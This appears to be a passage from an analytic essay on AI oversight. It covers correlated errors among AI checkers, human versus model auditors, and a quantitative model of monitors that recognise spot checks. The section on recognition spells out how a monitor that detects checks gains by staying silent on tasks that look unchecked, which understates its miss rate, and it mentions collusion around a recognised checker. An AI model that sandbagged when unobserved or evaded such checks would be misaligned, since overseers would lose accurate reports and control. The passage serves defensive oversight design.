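Using a checker from another company reduces shared errors, but the size of the reduction varies widely. In the product-labelling study, correlations were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's study, the difference was only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the original nine had been worth. Even changing the type of checker may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a purpose-built grading model.

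A separately trained checker can match the monitors in skill, but it costs more to run than a small frozen model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares two ways of extracting figures from company accounts. Having a small Claude model write drafts and a stronger one review them cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone, and took about three times as long. Neither method let any errors through. In the wider experiment, almost every review checked either nothing or everything, and the switch between the two came close to the point where the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. At least one AI reviewer therefore responds to the cost of effort much as the monitors in the worked example do.

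People are the most independent of the three. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. In forecasting, two people's errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.77 for two models. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that two AI reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

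However, independent errors are of little use if the checker lacks skill, since a person who tossed a coin would also make errors unrelated to any model's. In the test with photographs, people wrongly rejected 36% of the real ones, while the models rejected none. On images from the hardest generator, people did no better than chance, although the models did far worse and caught only 6%. Tan and colleagues also had fewer than three human judgements per image on average, and the noise from such small samples makes a correlation look lower than it is.

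People missed 35% of the AI-made photographs. If a human auditor misses 35% of flaws, a monitor misses 10%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the auditor catches only 22% of the flaws the monitor misses. A separately trained model as accurate as the monitor catches 36% of them, even if its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the monitor's. On work that people do well, a person can be the better checker. A person as accurate as the monitor catches 63% of the monitor's misses if the correlation is still 0.3.

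Expert judgement is also slow. The 45 scientists in the study of reviews spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, so people were not the more skilled checkers there either. They may check even less well when overloaded. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and starts approving cases without looking, so that beyond some point, sending the reviewer more cases lets more dangerous ones through. The paper assumes this tiredness rather than demonstrating it, but the assumption is consistent with what happened at the software company, where overloaded reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

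### How recognition weakens a check

Language models can often tell when a task is a test, and sometimes say so, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. A monitor that can partly recognise spot checks will adjust its behaviour to how each task looks. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the overseer checks, *s* the share of those that the monitor suspects, and *f* the share of the other tasks that it wrongly suspects. Of all tasks, *p*(1 − *s*) look unchecked but will get a check, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) look unchecked and will not. When a task looks unchecked, the chance of a check is therefore

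*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the overseer checks 25% of tasks, which is the threshold when pay for the rest is flat. If the monitor spots 80% of checks and wrongly suspects 10% of unchecked tasks, the chance that a task that looks unchecked is actually checked is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.675), or about 7%. The monitor does better by staying silent on these tasks, which make up 72.5% of the total. To bring the chance back to 25%, the overseer has to check 60% of all tasks. The table keeps false suspicions at 10% and varies the share of checks the monitor spots.

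| Checks that the monitor spots | Chance of a check on tasks that look unchecked, at a real rate of 25% | Real rate needed to restore 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 38% |
| 80% | 7% | 60% |
| 95% | 2% | 86% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 97% |

If a monitor can recognise checks, they will also understate how often it misses flaws. Suppose it spots 80% of checks and wrongly suspects 25% of unchecked tasks. It examines the tasks it suspects and misses flaws on 3% of them, but misses flaws on 30% of the rest. The overseer's spot checks would then show missed flaws on 8.4% of tasks, when the true figure across all tasks would be 22.6%.

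The overseer can compensate by raising the reward for accuracy. If a correct report under a spot check earns 3.6 instead of 1, a 7% chance of a check is enough to make effort worthwhile, and the overseer can keep the real rate of checks at 25%. With a tenfold reward, the threshold share rises from 2.5% to about 10%, still far below 60%. No reward would be large enough if the monitor could recognise every check.

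### Choosing what to check after the report

The overseer can also hide which tasks will be checked by drawing them at random from ordinary work after the monitor has reported. The monitor then suspects checked and unchecked tasks equally often, so *s* equals *f* and the chance of a check is the real rate however suspicious the monitor is. This protection fails if the draw isn't random. For example, if human auditors avoid long code changes, a monitor in training could learn to examine only the short ones without knowing that audits exist.

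Monitors can recognise tasks with planted flaws more easily, because the overseer has to prepare them before the monitor sees them. Their threshold share was 12.5%, half that of spot checks on ordinary tasks. If monitors recognise 80% of the prepared tasks and wrongly suspect 10% of ordinary tasks, the share has to rise to 39%, and random spot checks after the report are the better choice. The overseer could make prepared tasks harder to recognise by making them more realistic or by giving ordinary tasks some of the same suspicious features. If monitors wrongly suspected 60% of ordinary tasks instead of 10%, the required share of prepared tasks would fall to 22%.

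The same formula applies to honest partners under peer comparison. Their threshold share was 78% when monitors could not recognise them, and it rises to 94% if monitors recognise them 80% of the time and mistake 10% of other partners for them. Frozen checkers are the most likely to be recognised because their habits are fixed. Pricing agents can likewise collude around an outsider they have identified.

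Making a checker more independent can make it easier to recognise. An old copy of the monitor blends in well but shares its blind spots, while a person or a very different model catches more of the monitor's mistakes but is easier to spot. If monitors report separately, the overseer can avoid this trade-off by pairing their reports with a checker's afterwards, so that no monitor sees its partner before reporting. If the checkers have to discuss the work with each other, their writing style may identify them even if the overseer hides their names.
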